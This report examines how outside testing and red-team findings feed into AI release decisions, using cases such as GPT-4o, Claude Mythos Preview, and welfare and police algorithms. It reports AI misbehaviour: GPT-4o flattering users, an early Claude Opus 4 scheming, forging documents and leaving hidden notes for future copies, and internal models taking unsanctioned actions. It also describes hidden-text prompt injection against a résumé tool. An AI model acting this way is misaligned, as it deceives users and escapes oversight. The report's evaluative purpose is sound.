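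Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September. He proposed that companies take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, includes embedded evaluators and compulsory testing and auditing among five principles for legislation. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

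An evaluator who works on site can see things that someone testing only the finished model can't, such as a worrying result that staff explained away during training. But an outsider who spends a year among friendly colleagues may come to share their assumptions, as Ren's interviewee described. Rotating the evaluators and having someone other than the company pay them would help.

The main argument for compulsory reviews is that nobody can check a company's claims without them. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares the situation to a law requiring Walmart to publish its income in a world without auditors, where investors couldn't tell whether the figure was correct. A voluntary scheme also lets the least careful company opt out.

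Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition for market share produces bad outcomes but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He points out that Amodei's company was winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and was preparing to go public. A leading company may benefit from rules that are costly for its rivals. That is a reason to examine the details of its proposals, though it doesn't make outside testing a bad idea.

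In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

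Under the fee rule, evaluators are paid the same whatever they find, but one who fails this year's model may still lose the contract for next year's. The 72-hour reporting deadline can also leave a gap, because it runs from the end of the assessment. If evaluators discover a serious danger on the second day of a month-long assessment, the 72 hours would not start for another four weeks.

Evaluators would not need a licence under the draft bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Licensing would let the government keep out incompetent evaluators and punish those who go easy on clients. Registration alone may make an evaluator look officially approved even though nobody has checked its competence. But a licensing office would have to know what a good evaluation looks like, and experts still disagree about that. It could also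 exclude small research groups that can't afford the paperwork, or an evaluator who has embarrassed the government. One compromise would be to register evaluators now and have a public body repeat a sample of their tests, which would show who does poor work without first requiring a licensing exam.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected to the whole draft. He called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that the draft could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise wording that affected state laws.

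Opponents of compulsory testing have three practical worries. The most serious for the largest models is leaks, because every evaluator with deep access could reveal trade secrets, attack methods or the model itself. Strict security can reduce this risk. For example, evaluators can work on the company's own machines, but they then have to trust those machines to give accurate results.

Four weeks of outside testing is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on computing, but it could use up the yearly profit of a firm with a dozen staff and one hiring tool. The testing requirement could therefore grow with the number of people the system affects. A vendor's customers could also share one test of the common product, though each would still need to calculate its own selection rates.

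Expertise is the hardest to supply quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined OpenAI's proposals for federal rules and concluded that most of what the proposed system would need, including institutions to assess models, did not yet exist. If a law required hundreds of evaluations next year, many would probably be quick ones done by people new to the work. A law could start with the few most capable models and expand as evaluators gain experience. Waiting for enough evaluators before passing any law is less promising, since New York's example suggests that few companies will pay for a demanding audit if they can avoid one.

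### Grades of audit

A company can say that outsiders audited its system whether the auditor spent a week typing questions or six months with the internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences clear. They range from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous checking designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It also calls for oversight of the auditors, clear liability rules and many more people qualified to do audits.

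A grade measures how thoroughly a system was audited, so a system with serious flaws could still get a high grade. Companies may advertise the grade to buyers as if it were a safety rating, so each certificate should also include the audit's main findings.

Nobody has agreed on similar grades for hiring tools, but a buyer could ask the screening tool's provider whether the auditor recalculated the ratios from raw records or accepted a summary, whether the auditor ran the tool or only read about it, and whether the auditor could have published a bad result without the provider's permission.

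## How findings enter the release decision

Reviewers can show that a system has a flaw, but somebody then has to decide whether the organisation may release it anyway. The path from finding to decision usually has six steps:

1. Before testing, the organisation writes its release criteria, the conditions that the system must meet to be released.
2. The testers rate the severity of each finding and compare it with the criteria.
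3. The engineers propose a fix, or a limit on how customers can use the system.
4. The testers and engineers estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after fixes and safeguards are in place.
5. A named person or board, separate from the testers, decides.
6. Whoever decided records the reasons, including any objections they overruled.

The criteria should also state what happens if the system misses them. "If the impact ratio for a job is below 0.85, the tool does not score applications for that job" leaves much less to argue about on the day before launch than "An impact ratio of at least 0.85 for each job." Testers may still find a flaw that no criterion covers, so it helps to let any tester file a written objection that the decision-maker has to answer.

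### What the EU rules require

Article 9(8) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set their metrics and thresholds before they test. Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, because individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. The text on the European Commission's page doesn't specify who makes these judgments or by what measure.

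The same paragraph ranks the remedies. Providers must first eliminate or reduce a risk through design, as far as that is technically feasible. They must then add controls for risks they can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. If a provider could stop its tool from leaking personal data, it can't just warn about leaks in the manual. Providers could adopt this order now, before the duties apply.

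The EU code for the most capable general-purpose models is more detailed. Under Measure 4.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a company defines risk tiers for each of the main risks, based at least partly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also describe in advance the safeguards each tier would require.

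The company then adds a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have failed to bring out everything it can do, and users may get around the safeguards. For example, a company that considers a model too dangerous once it completes 50% of a set of cyberattack tasks might treat 35% as the limit. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

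Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that the risks will soon stop being acceptable, it must restrict, withhold, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again. Under Measure 7.2, it must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification, an account of how it made the decision, and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions would be useful to include in any decision record, because readers would know when to reopen the question.

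Under both sets of rules, the company sets its own standard for what is acceptable. The AI Office can at least read the company's reasoning and challenge it.

### Who decides and who can waive the rules

The testers shouldn't make the release decision, because a tester who will be blamed for a delay has a reason to rate a flaw as minor. The head of sales is an equally poor choice. A small provider might choose its operations director, and a large one might choose a board that includes a lawyer and someone who handles customer complaints. In either case, the record should name one person, since committee members can each assume that someone else looked at the evidence.

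Under M-25-21, a named official at a US federal agency accepts the risk, but only the agency's chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice. A programme manager who is late with an impact assessment therefore can't excuse the programme from it, and neither can the vendor. But the chief AI officer works for the same agency and may also be responsible for getting it to use more AI.

### The possible decisions

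| Decision | When it makes sense | For the screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The system meets every criterion, and the residual risk is acceptable | All employers can buy it |
| Release with limits | The risk is acceptable only for some users, uses or features | It scores some jobs and not others |
| Delay | The engineers can probably fix the problem soon | The launch moves by three weeks |
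| Withhold | No available fix or limit is good enough | The provider drops the product |
| Withdraw | Unacceptable harm comes to light after release | Customers go back to the old version |

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September, the company had concluded that Astra reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold and announced a broad release in which only trusted testers would initially get the strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

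A company can withhold a model from customers and still use it internally. In August 2026, Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work. Anthropic had no plans to release the model externally, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to sell. Model 2 is therefore poor evidence that a safety review stopped a release.

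### Three findings on the screening tool

Suppose the provider of the résumé-scoring tool plans to launch it for twelve kinds of job, and the reviews produce three findings. The numbers are invented.

| Finding | Criterion written before testing | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One applicant's details appear in another's explanation | No leaks | 3 in 2,000 runs | Delay the launch until the fault is fixed |
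| Fewer women put forward for one job, warehouse supervisor | Impact ratio of at least 0.85 for each job, or the tool doesn't score that job | 0.72 | Switch the tool off for that job |
| A rude explanation ("lazy job-hopper") | At most 1 in 1,000, and none about a protected characteristic | 2 in 10,000 runs | Accept and monitor |

At the measured rate, an employer with 5,000 applications would have seven or eight leaks. The engineers propose hiding the explanations, which would keep the launch on schedule. One tester objects that if text from a second résumé reached the model, the score may also have been based on both applicants. Hiding the explanations would leave the fault in place and remove its only visible sign. The operations director, who makes the decision, agrees with the tester and delays the launch.

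For the warehouse job, the tool put forward 100 of 400 men (25%) and 54 of 300 women (18%). The gap is statistically significant (z is about 2.2), but the sales director points out that the provider tested twelve jobs, and that even an unbiased tool would have roughly a 28% chance of showing a gap this improbable in at least one of them. The argument is sound, and without a written rule it might have been enough to keep the tool on for that job. But the provider's rule switches the tool off for any job where the women's rate divided by the men's is below 0.85, whether or not chance is to blame, and here the ratio is 0.72. The provider can collect more data and ask again.

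Switching the tool off leaves some risk too, because recruiters will read the warehouse applications themselves and may favour men more than the tool did. The director asks the customer to calculate its own selection rates for that job.

The rate of rude explanations easily meets the criterion. Even allowing for chance, the true rate is probably below 7 in 10,000. But both cases involved people with many short jobs, so the testers run 500 more résumés of that kind before the director accepts the risk.

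The record can fit on one page. It contains the table, the director's name and reasons, and the sales director's objection that the warehouse job belongs to the largest customer. The decision lapses after six months, or earlier if the provider changes the underlying model, because the test results would then be for a different product.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

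The update had passed its formal tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk to each new version had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about tone and style, and none named sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy either. Its managers released the update on the strength of the favourable numbers, despite a few testers' unease.

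The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. The company also measured problems such as made-up facts and deception, but largely to track progress. The release criteria therefore missed the model's flattery, which hurt ordinary users. The user trial couldn't make up for this, because people tend to like being flattered, and the flattery may even have improved the trial's results. One of the training changes rewarded answers that earned a thumbs-up, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse.

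OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its rules. Behavioural problems can now block a release even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. OpenAI also planned to add sycophancy tests and an early trial for users who want to give feedback. The launch was easier to reverse than most because OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and still had the old version, whereas a company can't take back a model that it has let people download.

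### Claude Opus 4 and the advice not to deploy

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for deception and sabotage. Apollo found more strategic deception than in any other leading model it had studied. The model tried to write self-spreading worms, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo didn't think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, but advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release.

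Anthropic had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of this to a known fault in early versions, which obeyed almost any harmful instruction from the company or developer setting the model up. The engineers found they had accidentally left out the only training dataset about such instructions. They doubted that this was the whole cause and made several changes to the training. Anthropic also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", which few real customers would do.

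Anthropic then released the final version in May 2025. Apollo had tested an earlier version, and Anthropic changed the model before releasing it, so the company didn't strictly override Apollo's advice. But it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others already on the market.

That conclusion may well have been right. In one set of tests on deceptive apps, for example, early versions complied with almost every request, but the final version's compliance fell back to the much lower level of previous models. Still, the evidence for release came from the company, while the outside evidence counted against it. Anthropic could have settled the matter by asking Apollo to repeat its tests. A contract with an outside evaluator can require this whenever the evaluator has advised against a release.

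### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of partners, who could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

Anthropic attributes the restriction to what Mythos Preview did with real software. With little human help, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases built working attacks on them. In one test, which involved turning known Firefox crashes into attacks, it succeeded reliably and could use four separate bugs. Claude Opus 4.6, the previous best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and could use only one bug, unreliably.

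Standard tests contributed little to the release decision. Mythos Preview solved every problem in a well-known set of hacking challenges, and Anthropic no longer considered that test informative. Outside testers reported that it was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. Anthropic concluded that the risks from biological weapons and the other catastrophic risks its policy covers remained low, and its assessment of novel chemical and biological weapons held even for a general release.

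No written threshold required the restriction. Anthropic states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", referring to its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. Under those rules alone, Anthropic could have put the model on general sale.

The restriction was partly a way to give partners time to repair their software. When Anthropic later admitted more partners, it predicted that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber abilities would arrive soon. The partners would need to finish their repairs by then.

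### A fraud model that stayed in use

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to select requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for staff to check for fraud. The department said in an annual report that its fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination", but withheld the results. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, reports that the department did so for fear of helping fraudsters. The charity later obtained an analysis from February 2024 under freedom of information law. It showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

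DWP published a fuller assessment the next year, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025). It compares how often the model referred people in each group to staff, and how often staff then rejected the request, which DWP counts as a correct referral. DWP calls a ratio "notable" if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, a version of the four-fifths rule.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
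|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

People aged 55 to 65 were 2.8 times as likely to be referred, and a smaller share of those referrals were correct, so they were more than 2.8 times as likely to be referred wrongly. The ratio for people over 65 was 49, but they made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. Their referrals were correct about as often as those of UK nationals, which satisfies one part of the sufficiency measure, but a non-UK national with an honest request was much more likely to be checked.

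The department saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept using the model while retraining it. It gave four main reasons. A person makes every decision, without being told that the model referred the case. When staff approved a request, the median delay was one day. The model is about three times as effective as random checks at finding fraud. Retraining would probably reduce the disparities.

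Some of these reasons are better than others. Hiding the referral's origin from staff does guard against rubber-stamping, and the department also mixes in randomly chosen cases. But the median wait doesn't show how long the longest waits were, and people who ask for an advance are often short of money. The benefits also look modest. In a letter to Parliament, DWP estimated that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff rejected. It credited its wider controls with preventing much more fraud indirectly.

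The assessment sets a threshold for noticing a disparity but none for acting on one, so no result would have required the department to stop. Amsterdam, by contrast, abandoned its own welfare-fraud model after a pilot. The British assessment also attributes the decision to no named person, only to "the Department", which did the analysis too. It covers only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered the department's equality questions. The British model could be treating disabled people or ethnic minorities much worse, and the published figures would not show it.

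The IMA, a public body that protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, has since visited the department and seen classified information. It was satisfied that the model doesn't use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor (IMA, 2026). This makes deliberate targeting unlikely but doesn't explain the ratio of 2.27, since a model can infer nationality from other details.

In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked for referral rates by protected characteristic. The minister's answer, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none, saying that the department doesn't use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The wording is narrow, because the Advances model refers requests to staff for review. A month later, the department was testing another model, which selects existing Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To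 Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department again promised that staff would make all the decisions.

### Fixed thresholds or expert judgement

People who favour fixed thresholds want the decision settled before anyone has a product to sell. If the threshold is fixed, outsiders can check whether a company kept to it, and companies know what they have to achieve. Investors made the second point in June 2026, when the US government was influencing who got access to new models. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, complained of "a moving target" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

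In the same article, Siméon Campos, who founded an AI startup, warned that companies could game the benchmarks. A threshold also fails if its test stops being informative, as happened with Mythos Preview, or if nobody thought to measure the danger, as with GPT-4o.

Until early 2026, Anthropic's policy was to check whether a model had crossed a threshold that required a particular set of protections. It still has to report on its thresholds, but now gives more weight to an overall risk assessment, which its Responsible Scaling Officer makes after experts have written up the evidence. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic concedes that these assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgement, and that it found oversights late in testing which could have led it to underestimate the model. Staff reports about a model's strengths are also hard for outsiders to check.

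Companies also reach different judgements. While OpenAI was slowing Astra's release in August, Anthropic said its most capable models didn't need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differed, but readers couldn't tell from the two announcements whether they were.

In the four cases above, judgement worked best when it made the decision stricter. GPT-4o's testers were uneasy about a model that had passed, and Anthropic restricted a model that its own policy would have allowed it to sell. The decisions were more doubtful when judgement was used to excuse a bad result, such as the DWP's disparities. Four cases prove little, particularly as companies seldom publish cases where an expert's worry turned out to be groundless. But they suggest a workable compromise, in which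 a system is released only if it meets every threshold, and can still be held back if the experts object. Any exception needs approval from someone senior to the person who normally decides, and the organisation publishes the reason.

This would cause some unnecessary delays. Delaying a hiring tool usually means losing a few weeks of sales. Delaying a model that could help hospitals repair their software can also do harm, so the board should estimate that harm too.

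### Commercial and time pressure

OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public in September 2026, and Axios described them as trying to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe. An AI researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He added that employees tend to be more worried the more senior they are.

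A board that refuses a customer also risks losing the business to a rival. After a dispute with Anthropic over safety limits, the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026).

Public bodies face similar pressure even without competitors. The minister told Spencer, in the answer UK Parliament published, that the British government has committed the DWP to £14.6 billion of gross savings from fraud, error and debt by 2031. An official who switches off a fraud model has to explain the lost savings, even if they are small.

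All of this shows a financial motive, but showing that the motive changed a particular decision is much harder, because managers rarely write down that they released something for the money. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o comes closest to showing it, since the company admitted that it had let users' approval outweigh its testers' doubts. OpenAI also delayed Astra, an important product, while preparing to sell shares, which is evidence against the motive deciding releases.

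The pressure also applies to models that the public never sees. Anthropic's staff were already using Model 2 heavily in August, as Axios reported, although the company had no plans to sell it. Internal models can still be unsafe. Fortune reported that models Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally took unsanctioned actions in the real world, including the attack on Hugging Face.

A company needs to decide whether its staff may use a model well before it decides whether to sell it. It gets much of a model's commercial value as soon as its engineers start using it, and the model may then have access to the company's code and computers. Measure 4.2 of the EU code covers a model's development and use as well as its sale. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview's behaviour for 24 hours before allowing widespread internal use, the first time it had held a review at that stage.

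## Fixing what was found and testing the fix

The launch of the screening tool is on hold because one applicant's details appeared in another's explanation in 3 of 2,000 runs. The provider assigns the finding to the head of document processing, with a deadline three weeks away. Before anyone changes anything, she checks the logs and finds that all three leaks happened when two résumés arrived in the same second and the file converter stored both in one place. The model had accurately described the text it received, so the engineers give each application its own storage rather than use the more obvious remedy of instructing the model to mention only the applicant it is scoring.

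Repeating ordinary runs is a weak way to test a fix for such a rare fault. If the fix had changed nothing, 100 runs would still show no leak about 86% of the time, and 2,000 runs would show none about 5% of the time. Because the engineers know the cause, they can run a much stronger test by submitting résumés two at a time. The old version leaks in about 10% of these runs and the new version leaked in none of 500, so the new rate is probably below 0.6%. Only about 1.5% of ordinary runs involve two résumés arriving in the same second, so the rate in normal use is probably below about 1 in 10,000.

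The tester who reported the leak closes the finding, since the engineer who wrote the fix has a stake in its success. The team adds the paired-arrival test to the nightly set because a later change to the converter could bring the fault back. If the retest had failed, the team would have needed another remedy or a signed decision to accept the residual risk.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend much the same loop, including a check that fixes don't create new problems. Without it, they write, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". They also accept that an organisation need not fix everything its red team finds, so someone has to set priorities. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiply the two. This sorts a long list quickly, but the lowest likelihood score covers chances from one in a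 million to almost 5%. That is another reason to rank potential catastrophes separately, by severity.

### Choosing a remedy

Article 9 of the AI Act puts design changes ahead of controls, and controls ahead of information and training. The hidden-text finding shows why this order makes sense. The provider could turn each page into an image and extract the text from that, so that the model receives only what a recruiter could see. This removes the weakness, at some extra cost per application. The provider could instead keep the old converter and send suspicious files to a person. The weakest option is to warn recruiters about hidden text, because they may forget the warning when they have many applications left to review.

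The article, as published on the European Commission's page, also requires providers to consider how their measures interact and how much technical knowledge they can expect from the deployer. The British toolkit is looser and lets a team avoid, limit, transfer or accept a risk. One of its examples of transfer is telling users that they rely on the outputs at their own risk. Such a warning may affect who pays for a mistake, but it doesn't help the applicant who lost an interview.

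A developer can respond to a red-team finding by retraining the model on examples of the attack paired with the right response. This can work well, but the model may learn to recognise only those examples and not other versions of the attack, or may respond too cautiously to innocent requests that resemble them. Retraining is also slow, and a company that rents its model usually can't do it.

A filter, a separate program that checks what goes into or comes out of the model, is faster to add. It usually fails by catching little beyond the reported wording. It also produces false alarms. Suppose 50 of 5,000 applicants hide text in their applications, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It flags 45 applicants who hid text and 99 who did not. Automatically rejecting flagged applications would do more harm than the hidden text did, so a person should read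 them.

Removing a tool or permission is often the most dependable remedy because it works however the model behaves. For example, a screening tool without access to email can't invite the wrong person to an interview. The drawback is losing the feature, and product managers tend to ask for it back a few months later. Limiting who may use the system can help when a model has dangerous abilities, though people share and steal accounts. Such limits don't stop dishonest applicants, since anyone may apply for a job.

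Some flaws have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied images altered to cause misclassification for over a decade, with little progress on making image classifiers robust to them. Ordinary computing has a few such flaws too, such as Spectre, a family of weaknesses in modern processors. The industry patches known attacks and adds layers of defence that make new attacks harder. Sinha's team recommends the same for AI, along with designs that stay safe when an attack on the model succeeds.

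The failure rates of two layers of defense can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. If hidden text works on the model 31% of the time and a filter misses one attempt in ten, multiplying gives a combined success rate of about 3%. But the attempts that get past the filter may be the best crafted, which also work best on the model, so the provider has to attack both layers together to measure the actual rate.

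### Retesting with variations the developers have not seen

Developers who have a list of successful attacks can block every attack on it and still leave the weakness unfixed, often unintentionally. The retest therefore needs attacks of the same kind that the developers have never seen. If the original attacks used hidden text, the new ones could use other file types, languages and ways of making words invisible to a reader.

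Suppose the provider's first fix is a filter that looks for white lettering and the phrases quoted in the finding. The second fix is the converter that reads the page as an image. These results are invented.

| Test | No fix | Filter | Image converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original doctored files: undeserved high scores in 200 attempts | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Unseen variations, a fresh set for each fix: undeserved high scores in 200 attempts | 58 | 44 | 1 |
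| Honest résumés with unusual layouts: number held back or misread, of 300 | 0 | 27 | 5 |

The filter had barely reduced the weakness, and it was holding back honest applicants who had used white text on a dark sidebar, a common résumé design. A provider that ran only the first test would have announced that the filter solved the problem.

To run a test like this, the red team can report half of the variations it writes and keep the other half for the retest. Each held-back set works only once, because after the developers have seen which files got through, they will fix those too. The next retest then needs new variations. The toolkit recommends that people outside the project team run such tests.

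The fairness reviewers should also recalculate their ratios after a security fix. If most of the 27 résumés came from people who use assistive software, the filter would have fixed a security flaw but created a disability discrimination problem.

### Reducing a disparity

The tool is still switched off for the warehouse supervisor job, where it put forward 25% of men and 18% of women. The best outcome would be to find a criterion that causes the gap and doesn't matter for the job. For example, if the tool gives points for forklift experience and supervisors never drive forklifts, the provider can drop that criterion without knowing any applicant's sex.

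When no such criterion turns up, engineers can intervene in the data, in training or at the decision threshold.

| Where | Cost | Legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A new training run, and records of who belongs to which group | Strict conditions on using sensitive data in the EU |
| Training | Control of the training process, and usually some accuracy | As above, and US courts have not settled when taking race or sex into account in training is itself discrimination |
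| One threshold for everyone | Very little work, but more wrong selections or fewer right ones | Few obstacles |
| A separate threshold for each group | Very little work, but it needs each person's group at the moment of decision | Often illegal |

The usual way to correct the data is reweighting, which makes some past cases count for more than others during training. Each case's weight is the number of cases with the same group and outcome that would be expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose past recruiters judged 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women suitable. If sex and outcome were unrelated, there would be 250 suitable people of each sex. Each suitable woman therefore gets a weight of 250/200, or 1.25, and each suitable man 250/300, or about 0.83. For unsuitable candidates the weights are reversed, with 1.25 for men and about 0.83 for women. Reweighting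 is a good correction if the recruiters were prejudiced, but if the difference in suitability was real, the model learns something false.

Engineers can change the goal of training without changing the data. They train the model to minimise E + λG instead of E alone, where E is the model's errors, G is the gap between groups, and λ is a number they choose. A higher λ makes the gap smaller but increases errors. To find a good value, they have to train the model repeatedly.

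Setting a lower cut-off for women would quickly close the warehouse gap, but it would be illegal in the United States. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-offs on employment tests, or adjust the scores, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. EU law permits measures that favour a disadvantaged group only within narrow limits. An employer also faces less legal risk if it repairs a tool before using it to assess real applicants. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding a firefighters' promotion exam because of the racial pattern in its results.

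A provider that rents its language model from another company can rarely change the data or the training. Its remaining options are usually to change the criteria or the instructions, or to set a shared cut-off.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam had full control of its model and tried the data remedy. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation, a first screening then done by caseworkers. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. Investigators could demand bank statements from flagged applicants or visit their homes. The city gave its documents and code to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, who published their investigation in 2025.

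The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. Staff tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

The city had chosen to compare the share of each group's applicants that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, this share was 17.7% for people without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% for people with it. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. By a different measure, the share of flags that were mistaken, Dutch citizens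 fared worse, at 40% against 33% for non-citizens.

The city also took the unusual step of measuring bias among its caseworkers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republication of the MIT Technology Review article, reports that the caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

Engineers reweighted the training data by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. They did not try to correct the model's bias against men. The journalists later found that the correction had widened another gap, between full-time parents and everyone else, which the city hadn't checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that reweighting for one characteristic would not guarantee fairness for combinations of them. A council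 representing benefit recipients wanted the experiment stopped.

The city went ahead with a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, which Lighthouse Reports dates to June to August. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look.

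The model probably flagged too many people because more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real recipients. A higher threshold would have corrected this. The reversal is less well explained. Some of it could be chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged a fifth of them, a 22% gap between the sexes would fall just short of statistical significance. The applicants of 2023 may also have differed from those of two years earlier.

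The project team asked for about another year, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge, ended the pilot in November 2023. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultancy. Stopping was reasonable, because the team could not rule out that the model discriminated, and real people were bearing the consequences of the test. But the city went back to caseworkers whose bias it had measured and not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, found this hard to accept. A promised report on bias among the caseworkers had been delayed several times by the time the journalists published.

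### The British police threshold

British police had an easier remedy and used it for about a month. Officers use software to compare images from sources such as security cameras with some 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software returns faces whose similarity to the image exceeds a threshold. The government commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to test the software.

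The laboratory measured how often a search returned a match when the right person was not in the database. At one of the lower threshold settings, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to figures reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women.

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced it. They reversed the order the following month. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, cites internal documents showing that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit.

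The fall from 56% to 14% includes both correct and false matches, so it doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. They probably lost many, because false matches alone could not account for a 42-point drop if the laboratory's rates were anywhere near right for real searches. The police therefore had a real loss to weigh, but they chose to keep the leads by putting all the harm on the people whom the software confuses most often, and they didn't tell the public. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights".

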